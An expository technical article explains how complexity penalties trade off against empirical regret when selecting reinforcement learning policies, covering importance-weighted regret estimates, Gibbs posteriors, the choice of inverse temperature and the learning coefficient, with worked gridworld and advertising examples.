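# How complexity penalties trade against empirical regret when a policy is selected

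## Policies, regret and the data used to judge them

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to make decisions from rewards. A program called the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives numbers that score the outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training selects one policy from a large set of candidates using a limited record of past attempts. A complexity penalty counts against a candidate for being complicated, however well it scores. Statisticians have used such penalties since the 1970s to choose among models of data. Recent work applies them to policies. When data are limited, this can lead to selecting a policy that earns less than another candidate.

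In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese across a grid of 11 by 11 open cells. In some episodes the cheese lies in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can lie anywhere. One kind of policy takes the mouse to the corner by a shortest path and ignores the cheese. Another takes it to the cheese, wherever it lies. The cheese policy is better, but it has to respond to the cheese's position. The two do equally well whenever the cheese is in the corner, so only episodes with the cheese elsewhere can show which is better. If the data include few of those episodes, which policy should the learner pick?

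### Return and regret

A policy assigns a probability to each available action given an observation. Here, an adjustable formula, usually a neural network, computes these probabilities, and its parameters, a list of numbers w, determine the policy. The learner has n trajectories as data, each containing the observations, actions and rewards from one complete episode, in order.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. In the cheese grid, the only reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, so the return is higher when the mouse gets there in fewer steps, and zero if time runs out first.

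Write R(w) for the expected return of policy w, and R_max for the highest expected return that any setting of the parameters achieves. The regret of the policy is the shortfall:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

Zero regret means the best policy among those available, which need not be the best conceivable.

In the simplest case, the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward, and its action doesn't affect which situation comes next. Murphy calls this a contextual bandit and gives online advertising as an example. Suppose a hundred kinds of visitor arrive equally often at a web page that can show advertisement A or B, and a click is worth 1. For eighty of the kinds, A gets a click with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. For the other twenty, the probabilities are reversed. The best policy shows each visitor the advertisement they are more likely to click and earns an average of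 0.60 per visit. Showing A to everybody earns 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so its regret is 0.04 per visit.

Much of the theoretical literature uses "regret" to mean the cumulative regret of an online learner, which has to act while it is still learning. This is the total the learner loses along the way compared with the best policy in hindsight, and theorists study how fast it grows with the number of steps T. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Murphy gives the best worst-case rate as √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. G(w), by contrast, is the regret of a single fixed policy, so more data improve the learner's estimate of it but do not change it. "A for everybody" has regret 0.04 on every visit, and after a thousand visits it has lost 40 clicks in expectation.

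### Why the lowest estimate misleads

The learner cannot observe G(w), so it computes an estimate, the empirical regret G_n(w), from the n recorded trajectories. This estimate varies by chance with the situations that arise and the rewards that follow. The trajectories often come from policies other than the one being judged, in which case the learner has to reweight each trajectory by how much more or less likely the candidate policy would have been to produce it. Elliott and colleagues use an estimate of this kind. It is unbiased for any one policy fixed in advance, meaning that its errors average out over many hypothetical records. The errors may not average out for a policy that the learner chose using the same estimates.

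Suppose the advertising record contains one showing of each advertisement to each kind of visitor, 200 trajectories in all. A learner that can assign either advertisement to each kind of visitor has 2^100 policies to choose from. It minimizes empirical regret by choosing, for each kind, the advertisement that drew a click, and breaking ties at random. At least one of the two draws a click with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, so the chosen policy appears to earn 0.76 per visit, more than any policy can earn. It has the right advertisement for only 60% of the kinds, so it actually earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per visit, less than "A for everybody" earns.

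The comparison is a little unfair because the learner was not given the information that A was the better blanket choice. A second learner therefore uses the same record to choose only between "A for everybody" and "B for everybody". The averages over many such records follow.

| Trajectories | Any assignment: estimated regret | Any assignment: true regret | A or B for all: estimated regret | A or B for all: true regret |
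|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.160 | 0.080 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | −0.047 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 1,800 | −0.024 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 4,000 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

At every sample size, the unrestricted learner's policy looks better on the recorded data than the restricted learner's. It actually performs worse until there are about 1,800 trajectories, after which its flexibility makes it perform better.

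A learner overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases. *Free Energy Minimization* (Jose and Simeone, 2020) defines the generalization gap as the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. With 200 trajectories, the gap is 0.240 for the unrestricted learner and 0.006 for the restricted one.

In work on decisions, the same effect is called the "winner's curse" or "optimizer's curse". *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that optimizing a policy on the data that also evaluate it favours candidates whose random errors happen to be positive, so the winner's estimate is biased even when the errors average zero. Evaluating the winner on separate data removes that bias, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this approach. But in the benchmark of *When Can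 You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), keeping the chosen policy and refitting only the auxiliary prediction model on held-out data made the estimate more optimistic.

The unrestricted learner could use held-out data to find that its policy earns 0.52, but this would not give it a better policy. Holding out data also leaves fewer trajectories for choosing a policy when the record is already short. A complexity penalty is meant to correct the choice of policy, and it uses the whole record.

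### Averaging over parameters

One way to get such a penalty is to measure how well the parameter settings do on average, rather than how well the best setting does. This Bayesian approach needs four terms. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) gives an example in which a reader can check all four by hand.

The data are the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed integer. It has two parameters, the first number and the integer added.

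- The prior is a probability for each setting of the parameters before the data arrive. MacKay lets both numbers be anything from −50 to 50 with equal probability, which makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 settings.
- The likelihood of a setting is the probability it gives to the observed data. Here that is 1 for "start at −1, add 4" and 0 for every other setting.
- The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled to sum to one. Here all of it lands on the one setting that fits.
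- The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior: 1/10,201, or about 0.0001. It is the probability that the theory as a whole gave to the data before anyone tuned it.

In a rival theory, the next number is cx³ + dx² + e, where x is the previous number and c, d and e are fractions. With c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11, it reproduces the sequence exactly, so its best fit is as good as that of "add 4". But the fractions could have taken many other values, and when MacKay averages over them, the theory's marginal likelihood is only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². If the two theories were equally probable at the start, the odds are now forty million to one in favor of "add 4".

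The marginal likelihood penalizes complex theories without a built-in preference for simple ones. A theory's probabilities over all possible data sets must sum to one, so a theory that can produce many different sequences gives little probability to any particular one. Equivalently, the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over parameter settings, and most settings of a flexible theory fit badly, which lowers the average. MacKay approximates the marginal likelihood as the best-fit likelihood times an "Occam factor", the fraction of the parameters' prior range that remains plausible given the data. This factor is tiny for a theory that needs many finely tuned parameters. A theory that is too simple also has a low marginal likelihood, because its best fit is poor.

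MacKay grants that the size of the penalty depends on the prior but holds that its direction does not. That seems right for priors spread over a broad range, but a prior that happened to be concentrated on the correct three fractions would eliminate the penalty.

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, showed what the averaging reduces to when data are plentiful. He notes that choosing by maximum likelihood always leads to the largest model. His criterion takes the logarithm of the maximum likelihood and subtracts ½ k log n, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Akaike's earlier criterion subtracts only k, so Schwarz's is stricter when there are eight or more observations. At n = 1,000, an extra parameter has to raise the log likelihood by about 3.5 before Schwarz's criterion favors adding it. A steady advantage in fit adds up in proportion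 to n, while the penalty grows only with log n, so a better but more complex model is rejected at first and selected once n is large enough.

This scheme does not apply directly to policies, because a policy assigns probabilities to actions and does not predict rewards. Elliott and colleagues therefore replace the likelihood with a decreasing exponential of the empirical regret. The resulting distribution over parameters is called the Gibbs posterior.

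### Four meanings of "simple"

The plainest meaning of "simple" is *few parameters*, the k in Schwarz's criterion. Parameters are easy to count, but the count is often a poor measure of complexity. *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005) computes the marginal likelihood of four models for all 512 ways of giving nine grid points one of two labels. One model has no parameters and gives every labeling probability 1/512. It is the simplest by parameter count, but it has a lower marginal likelihood than the others on neat labelings and a higher one on many irregular labelings, as a complex model should. Parameter count is usually no help in comparing policies. The corner policy and the cheese policy, for example, are two settings of the same network, so they have the same number of weights.

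A second meaning is *short description*. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so MacKay's sequence takes about 13 bits under "add n" and about 39 under the cubic rule. MacKay argues that, done with care, choosing the shortest message is the same procedure as choosing the highest marginal likelihood. On this view, description length is a useful way to picture the penalty but adds no separate criterion.

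"Simple" can also describe a *small policy class*. The learner restricted to two blanket policies was safe from overfitting because it had so few policies to choose from. Simplicity in this sense is a property of the whole set of candidates, since the same policy, "A for everybody", belongs to both the class of two and the class of 2^100. Guarantees that hold in any environment tend to use this sense, through measures such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which grow with the variety of behaviour in the class.

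The free energy formula for policies relies on the remaining sense, a *large volume of equivalent parameters*. Many settings of a neural network's parameters produce the same or nearly the same behaviour, and a policy is simple if a large region of parameter space around it performs almost as well. The learning coefficient measures how fast that region shrinks as "almost" becomes stricter. Because it is defined at a point in parameter space, it can distinguish two policies that share one network, unlike a parameter count or the size of the class. Elliott and colleagues describe the approach as complementary to measures of a whole class. Where "simple" appears without a qualifier, it has this sense.

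## How regret is turned into a marginal likelihood

Because a policy does not predict rewards, comparing policies by marginal likelihood first requires a stand-in for the likelihood, built from regret.

### From cost to probability

The usual choice is to make probability proportional to exp(−cost), because costs add along a trajectory, the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the exponential turns sums into products. Least-squares fitting relies on the same rule, since squared error is, up to constants, the negative log probability of normally distributed noise. In control theory the rule goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that steering a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost and estimating its state from noisy measurements lead to mirror-image equations. Emanuel Todorov extended the correspondence to a much wider class of systems in 2008, and Elliott and colleagues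 take the rule from this work.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes the version called "control as inference". He assigns each time step an imaginary yes-or-no event, "this step was optimal", with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for the step. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant can make them so. He then conditions on every step having been optimal. The probability of a trajectory becomes its probability under the environment's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, a trajectory that earns 1 less than another is about 2.7 times less probable.

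With random dynamics the construction has a flaw, because conditioning on success selects for luck as well as good choices. A gamble that yields a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability averages −5, but its value under this rule is log(½e⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about −0.69, so it looks better than a sure reward of −1. Levine calls this risk-seeking behaviour and removes it with approximate inference. Elliott and colleagues instead apply the exponential to a policy's estimated average regret, which gives a distribution over parameters rather than trajectories. Their scheme values the gamble at its average, so the sure reward ranks higher.

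### Judging a policy on another policy's data

Write g(τ) for the regret of a single trajectory τ: the best expected return from its starting position, minus the return it earned. If one policy w₀ collected all n trajectories, the exponential rule gives

exp(−g(τ₁)) × … × exp(−g(τₙ)) = exp(−n × average g)

This expression can serve as a likelihood only for w₀. The plain average of the recorded regrets does not depend on w, so it is the same for the cheese policy, the corner policy and a policy that walks into walls. Using it as the likelihood for every policy would multiply the prior by a constant, so the posterior would equal the prior.

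The plain average estimates the regret of whichever policies collected the data. In practice these are often earlier versions of the agent, because many training algorithms store trajectories and reuse them. Elliott and colleagues therefore let each trajectory τᵢ come from its own parameter setting wᵢ and correct for the difference by importance weighting. Let q_w(τ) be the probability that policy w produces trajectory τ. Then

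G(w) = Σ q_w(τ) g(τ) = Σ q_wᵢ(τ) × [q_w(τ) / q_wᵢ(τ)] × g(τ)

where the sums run over all trajectories. The second step only multiplies and divides by the same number, but it turns the regret of w into an average over trajectories that wᵢ produces. Each recorded trajectory thus supplies an estimate of G(w), once the ratio in brackets has weighted its regret. The empirical regret is the average of these estimates:

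G_n(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] × g(τᵢ)

Every term has expected value G(w), so the estimator is unbiased whichever policies wᵢ collected the data, as long as each gives some probability to every trajectory that w can produce.

The learner can compute the ratio without knowing how the environment works. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting position, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each resulting state and observation. The environment's factors are the same for both policies and cancel, which leaves only the action probabilities:

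q_w(τ) / q_wᵢ(τ) = Πₜ π_w(aₜ | oₜ₋₁) / π_wᵢ(aₜ | oₜ₋₁)

Here π_w(aₜ | oₜ₋₁) is the probability that policy w takes action aₜ after observation oₜ₋₁.

In an example small enough to check by hand, the mouse starts two cells to the right of the cheese and makes two moves, each left or right. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, with no discounting. The best return is 1, so "left, left" has regret 0 and any other sequence has regret 1. A policy that flips a fair coin at each step collected the data, and the candidate policy goes left with probability 0.8 at each step.

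Suppose the recorded trajectory is "left, right". The coin flipper produces it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the candidate with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The weight is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, so the trajectory contributes 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 to the candidate's empirical regret. If the floor were slippery and each move succeeded only nine times in ten, both probabilities would be multiplied by 0.81 and the weight would still be 0.64.

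| Moves | Regret | Probability under coin flipper | Probability under candidate | Weight | Weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 0 |
| left, right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| right, left | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| right, right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The coin flipper produces the four trajectories equally often, so the weighted regret averages (0 + 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.36. This is the candidate's true regret, since it misses the cheese with probability 1 − 0.64. The unweighted average would be 0.75, the regret of the coin flipper. But no single trajectory gives 0.36, and in long episodes the weights can multiply to very large values, which makes the estimate noisy.

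The choice of baseline in g(τ) can change how policies rank. A companion paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), subtracts each return from R_max, the best average return over all starting positions. Suppose the mouse starts near the cheese half the time, with a best return of 0.9, and far from it otherwise, with a best return of 0.5. Then R_max is 0.7, and a perfect run from the near start has a regret of −0.2. Measured against the best return from its own starting position, the same run has a regret of 0. The revised version of the stagewise paper uses this second baseline because its main theorem assumes that no trajectory has negative regret. Both baselines give the right average in the long run, but they can rank policies differently on a finite record because the importance weights multiply the baseline along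 with everything else.

### The Gibbs posterior, evidence and free energy

With an empirical regret for every policy, the remaining definitions follow the Bayesian pattern. The Gibbs posterior is

p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−nβG_n(w)) / Z

where φ(w) is the prior and the inverse temperature β is a positive constant. The marginal likelihood Z is now the average of exp(−nβG_n(w)) over the prior.

Since many settings of a network behave almost alike, the useful comparison is between regions of parameter space. The evidence of a region U is the part of that average that comes from U, and its free energy is minus the logarithm:

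Z(U) = ∫_U exp(−nβG_n(w)) φ(w) dw  and  F(U) = −log Z(U)

The posterior probability of a region U is Z(U)/Z. The posterior odds of U₁ against U₂ are therefore Z(U₁)/Z(U₂) = exp(F(U₂) − F(U₁)), so the region with lower free energy is more probable.

Suppose there are 100 trajectories. Region A holds 10% of the prior, and every policy in it has an empirical regret of 0.05. Region B holds 0.1% of the prior, and every policy in it has an empirical regret of 0.01.

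| β | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 + 5 = 7.30 | 6.91 + 1 = 7.91 | 1.8 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 2.30 + 10 = 12.30 | 6.91 + 2 = 8.91 | 30 to 1 for B |

In each sum, the first number is minus the logarithm of the region's share of the prior, and the second is nβ times its regret. The region with the smaller sum is favored. This is the larger region at β = 1, even though its policies have higher regret, and the smaller region at β = 2.

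Jose and Simeone describe the same posterior as the distribution over parameters that minimizes nβ times the average empirical regret plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The minimum value is the free energy of the whole parameter space. The name comes from thermodynamics, where free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. At high temperature, meaning small β, the posterior stays near the prior. As β grows, it concentrates on the policy with the lowest empirical regret. The unrestricted learner in the advertising example chose its policy this way and overfitted.

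### Why the form is exponential

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, give a justification that doesn't depend on the analogy with control. They consider someone who wants to know which parameter has the lowest expected loss and has a prior over the answer but no model of how the data arise. They require the update to be coherent, meaning that learning from one observation and then another must give the same posterior as learning from both at once.

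A simplified version shows why coherence leads to the exponential. Suppose an update multiplies the prior weight of each parameter by a factor h(l) that depends on its loss l, and then rescales. If losses add across observations, coherence requires h(l₁) × h(l₂) = h(l₁ + l₂). The factor 1/(1 + l) fails because two observations with a loss of 1 each would multiply the weight by ¼ if they arrived separately and by ⅓ if they arrived together. The only continuous, positive factors that meet this requirement are the exponentials, h(l) = exp(−βl).

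Bissiri and colleagues treat the posterior as a decision in which the analyst picks the distribution that minimizes expected loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior. They prove that this penalty must be the KL divergence for updates to be coherent, which yields the exponential update. Policy regret fits this scheme because nG_n(w) is a sum with one term per trajectory.

*Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) calls this definition of coherence "restrictive" and lists other ways to derive the same formula, including through PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the generalization gap.

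Coherence does not determine β, since every positive value satisfies the equation for h. Elliott and colleagues cite Bissiri and colleagues' theorem as determining the posterior with β = 1 "canonically". That claim seems too strong, because doubling every loss in a coherent update gives another coherent update. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge this and devote a section of their paper to ways of choosing the multiplier.

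### What β means and how to choose it

For ordinary statistical models, the loss has a fixed scale. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and probabilities must sum to one. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2, doubling the log-loss squares these to 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68 and no longer form a probability distribution. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that a loss in general has no such constraint and can be arbitrarily large or small.

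Regret is measured in units of reward, which are often arbitrary. If the reward for the cheese is raised from 1 to 2, every regret doubles, which has the same effect on the posterior as doubling β. In the example of the two regions, that alone would change the winner from A to B, though the task and the behaviour of every policy are the same. The dataset size at which the preference switches therefore also depends on β. Both n and β multiply the regret in the exponent, but only a larger n makes the estimate G_n(w) more accurate.

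The literature on generalized Bayesian inference, where β is usually called the learning rate, offers many ways to set it. Bissiri and colleagues suggest, as one option, asking the analyst how much some imagined evidence should change their odds. Someone who would shift their odds tenfold after 100 trajectories that show a regret gap of 0.05 has implicitly set β to ln 10 / (100 × 0.05), or about 0.46. This method is easy to apply to policies, but the answers can be imprecise. Bissiri and colleagues use a related method to group sixteen southern US states by their votes in 18 presidential elections. Raising a significance threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 changes their multiplier from 0.0036 to 0.0012. They describe the multiplier as "quite stable", but a threefold change could easily alter which of two closely matched policies is selected.

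Another of their options sets the multiplier on the loss by matching the loss expected from one observation to the loss expected from the prior. For squared error with a normal prior and noise of variance σ², the multiplier is 1/(2σ²), the same as in the normal likelihood. With a flat prior the multiplier is zero, and they advise against using this option in that case.

If losses are never negative, updating a prior on β with the data pulls β toward 0, because exp(−βl) is largest at β = 0, where the data have no effect on the posterior over policies. Bissiri and colleagues suggest an extra factor β^ξ to counteract this, but the product then peaks at β = ξ/l, so the analyst's choice of ξ largely determines β. *Generalized Bayesian Inference for Dynamic Random Dot Product Graphs* (2025) uses this approach for a squared-error loss, where the normal distribution suggests a value for ξ, but regret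 has no corresponding distribution.

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, argue that one cannot learn β from the same data as the parameters, so they split the data. For each value of β, they form the posterior on one part and score it by how well it predicts the other part or how well it covers the best parameter. However, they report a 2025 result by McLatchie and colleagues that, as the training sample grows, predictions become insensitive to β within any bounded range, so predictive scores no longer help to choose it. For policies, the natural counterpart would be to score each β by the regret of its posterior on held-out trajectories, which would leave less data for training.

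Most of the other proposals aim for accurate error bars. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes two of the best known. Lyddon and colleagues (2019) match the information in the Gibbs posterior to that in a posterior built by resampling the data, while Syring and Martin (2019) adjust β until the posterior's intervals contain the true value as often as they should. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) varies the learning rate from a quarter to four times its calibrated value. Lower rates give intervals that are too wide, and higher rates give intervals that miss the truth far too often. The paper proposes a method with no learning rate. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) keeps the rate but shifts and rescales the posterior samples afterwards, so that with enough data the error bars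 are the same for any β.

Much of this may not carry over to choosing a policy. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that in its problem the peak of the posterior targets the right quantity at any learning rate, and the learning rate changes only the spread. When the posterior is split between two separate regions of policies, β also determines which region holds most of it. Correcting the width of the error bars would not correct this effect.

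Elliott and colleagues define the posterior for any positive β and use different values for different purposes. They compare regions at β = 1, while their theory for estimating the learning coefficient lets β shrink as data accumulate, for instance as 1/log n. In their experiments they set nβ to 1,000 and tuned it together with the other sampler settings. If nβ is too small, the samples can drift to policies no better than a generic one. If it is too large, the sampler can start to improve the policy it is meant to measure. These choices are sensible in practice, but β = 1 still means something different in a game where the cheese is worth 1 than in a game where it is worth 100.

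### Whether this is Bayes' rule

One objection is that all this borrows the vocabulary of Bayes' rule without its meaning. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) make this precise in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, where they show that an exponential update is ordinary Bayesian updating if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise the update has no probability model of the data behind it, and they call the result a "decision posterior" rather than a "belief posterior".

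Regret fails this test in the two-move example. With β = 1, the sum of exp(−weighted regret) over the four possible trajectories is 4 for the best policy, which always goes left, 2.91 for the candidate and 2.10 for the coin flipper. A likelihood would give every policy the same total. Reweighting the trajectories cannot fix this, because the best policy scores 1 on every trajectory, while the others score less than 1 on some and never more than 1.

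McAlinn and Takanashi point out that adding a term that depends only on the data to every parameter's loss rescales the marginal likelihood Z but leaves the posterior unchanged. Two analysts who handle such terms differently could therefore agree on every posterior and still disagree about which of two models has more evidence. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that Z is not evidence in the usual sense and recommend comparing models by their predictions.

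This problem is serious when comparing separate models but much less so when comparing regions of one network. The regions share a loss, so the extra term multiplies Z(U₁) and Z(U₂) equally and cancels from their ratio, the posterior odds. Bissiri and colleagues avoid the problem for the same reason in their search for genetic markers linked to survival in 918 colon cancer patients. For each marker, they compare an effect of zero with a range of possible effects under a single loss.

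Comparing two networks requires measuring their regret from the same baseline. Suppose the best policy of one network earns 0.9 and the best policy of the other earns 0.6. If each network's regret is measured from its own best policy, both have a minimum regret of zero, and the difference of 0.3 is lost.

McAlinn and Takanashi also characterize the Gibbs posterior as the best randomized decision for someone who wants low loss, penalizes departures from a default distribution, and treats independent subproblems independently. On this reading, the prior is the default, and β is the weight on low loss relative to staying close to the default. When a problem has no natural independent parts, as with dependent time series, the KL penalty no longer follows uniquely from their argument.

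Bissiri and colleagues would resist this reading, since they regard the posterior as a genuine belief about which parameter has the lowest expected loss. The disagreement is partly about whether a belief needs a probability model of the data. The formula is the same either way, but under the decision reading the pull towards the prior needs a separate justification, such as protection against overfitting. Someone who cared only about expected return would put all the weight on the policy with the highest estimate, because mixing in a worse one can only lower the average.

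*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a different objection to control as inference, that its "posterior" does not track what the agent is uncertain about. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1, a second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and many others give slightly less than 1. Trying the second action once loses at most 3 in reward compared with the first action, and reveals which reward the second action gives. But its expected reward is 0 if both cases are equally likely, so an agent that chooses actions in proportion to exp(expected reward) rarely tries it. With 100 actions in total and a reward of 0.99 for each of the others, the agent tries it about once in 270 episodes. Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, tries it half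 the time.

A learner choosing from a fixed record has no experiments to plan, so that failure doesn't arise. A related weakness remains, because the Gibbs posterior depends on the data only through the estimate G_n(w) and ignores how reliable that estimate is. Two policies with the same prior weight and an empirical regret of 0.10 get the same posterior weight, even if the standard error is 0.01 for one and 0.20 for the other.

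## Where the complexity penalty comes from

The Gibbs posterior is defined by a prior and an empirical regret, with no explicit penalty for complexity. In the two-region example, region B had a penalty of 6.91 because it held only 0.1% of the prior. This penalty did not depend on the number of trajectories, because every policy in the region had the same regret. In a network, regret usually changes smoothly with the parameters, so a region of good policies has no sharp edge. As the learner gets more data, less of the region still counts as good, so the penalty grows.

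### From volume to a penalty

Let w₀ be a parameter with the lowest regret in its neighbourhood. Suppose for now that the learner knows the true regret G(w), and that β = 1. If a nearby parameter's regret is higher by r, the Gibbs posterior multiplies its weight by exp(−nr) relative to w₀, where n is the number of trajectories. With 100 trajectories, an excess regret of 0.001 leaves 90% of the weight, 0.01 leaves 37%, and 0.1 leaves less than 0.01%. The cutoff above which a parameter loses most of its weight is therefore an excess regret of about 1/n. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 lowers this cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001.

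Let V(ε) be the share of the prior that lies near w₀ and has an excess regret of at most ε. Suppose that V(ε) = cε^λ for small ε, where c and λ are positive constants. The share below the cutoff is then about cn^(−λ). Adding up the weights at every level t of excess regret gives the evidence more exactly:

Z = exp(−nG(w₀)) ∫ exp(−nt) cλt^(λ−1) dt = exp(−nG(w₀)) × cΓ(λ + 1) × n^(−λ)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(λ + 1) is a number that does not depend on n. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

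F = nG(w₀) + λ log n − log(cΓ(λ + 1))

The first term penalizes regret, and the second is the complexity penalty. The factor n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient, corresponds to MacKay's Occam factor.

### Worked values of λ

Let the excess regret be G = w², with w uniform between −1 and 1. Then G is at most ε when |w| ≤ √ε, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. For G = w⁴ the condition is |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The quartic is flatter near its minimum, so more of the prior lies below the cutoff. With 10,000 trajectories, the share is 10% for the quartic and 1% for the quadratic.

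With d independent quadratic directions, G = w₁² + … + w_d², the good parameters fill a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and the penalty is ½ d log n. This is the penalty in Schwarz's criterion, with d in place of his k.

The function G = w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, so its good parameters form a cross. Their share of the prior is √ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes the volume shrink a little more slowly as ε falls. In general V(ε) behaves like cε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1), where the whole number m is the multiplicity. Here m = 2, and the free energy gains a term −(m − 1) log log n.

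In the table below, each w is uniform between −1 and 1 and p is uniform between 0 and 1. The lowest regret is zero in every row, so the free energy consists entirely of the penalty and the constant.

| Regret | Share of prior within ε | λ | Free energy at n = 100 | Free energy at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2.42 | 4.73 |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1.25 | 2.40 |
| w₁²w₂² | ε^(1/2) × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2, with m = 2 | 1.23 | 3.01 |
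| w₁² + w₂² | (π/4) ε | 1 | 4.85 | 9.45 |
| p, with p ≥ 0 | ε | 1 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

The second and third rows have almost the same free energy at 100 trajectories, although one λ is twice the other. The larger λ gives a higher free energy when n is large, but at small n the constant and the log log term can offset the difference.

When the regret is a product of powers, we can calculate λ and m directly from exponents. Suppose G = u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d) and the volume element carries a factor |u₁|^(h₁) × … × |u_d|^(h_d). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that tie for the smallest. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example w₁²w₂⁴, whose ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4.

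A change of coordinates can turn other functions into products. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the regret w₁² + w₂² into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies the area element by |u₁|. The factor 1 + u₂² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for any analytic function, meaning one that equals its power series near each point.

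### Wrong actions and the boundary

The last row of the table is the natural case for policies. Regret is an average over trajectories, so it rises in proportion to the probability of a wrong action when that probability is small. In the two-move example, a policy that goes right with probability p at each step misses the cheese with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is close to 2p when p is small. Since p cannot be negative, the best policy, p = 0, is at the edge of the allowed range, and regret increases almost linearly from there. The share of the prior with regret at most ε is about ε/2, so λ = 1. Elliott and colleagues cover such minima with a variant of the shortcut, (h + 1)/ℓ, where ℓ is the power of the boundary coordinate. Here h = 0 and ℓ = 1, which again gives λ = 1.

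If a policy has k separate error probabilities and each one adds to the regret, the good parameters fill a corner with volume proportional to ε^k, so λ = k. Each error probability therefore adds log n to the penalty, twice what Schwarz's criterion adds for a parameter.

A probability that doesn't affect the return adds nothing to the complexity penalty. When the cheese is up and to the left, moving up and moving left both lie on a shortest path, so the policy can mix them in any proportion. The penalty comes only from keeping the probabilities of moving down and right close to zero.

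### The free energy formula

The learner has only the estimate G_n, which contains sampling noise. With β = 1, the formula for a small region U around w₀ becomes

F(U) = nG_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

Sumio Watanabe proved this for ordinary statistical models, with the log-loss in place of regret. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) traces the theorem's history. He found the average of F in 2001 for models that contain the true distribution, described its random behaviour in 2009, and extended the result in 2010 to models that do not contain the true distribution. Schwarz's criterion is the special case with λ = d/2 and m = 1.

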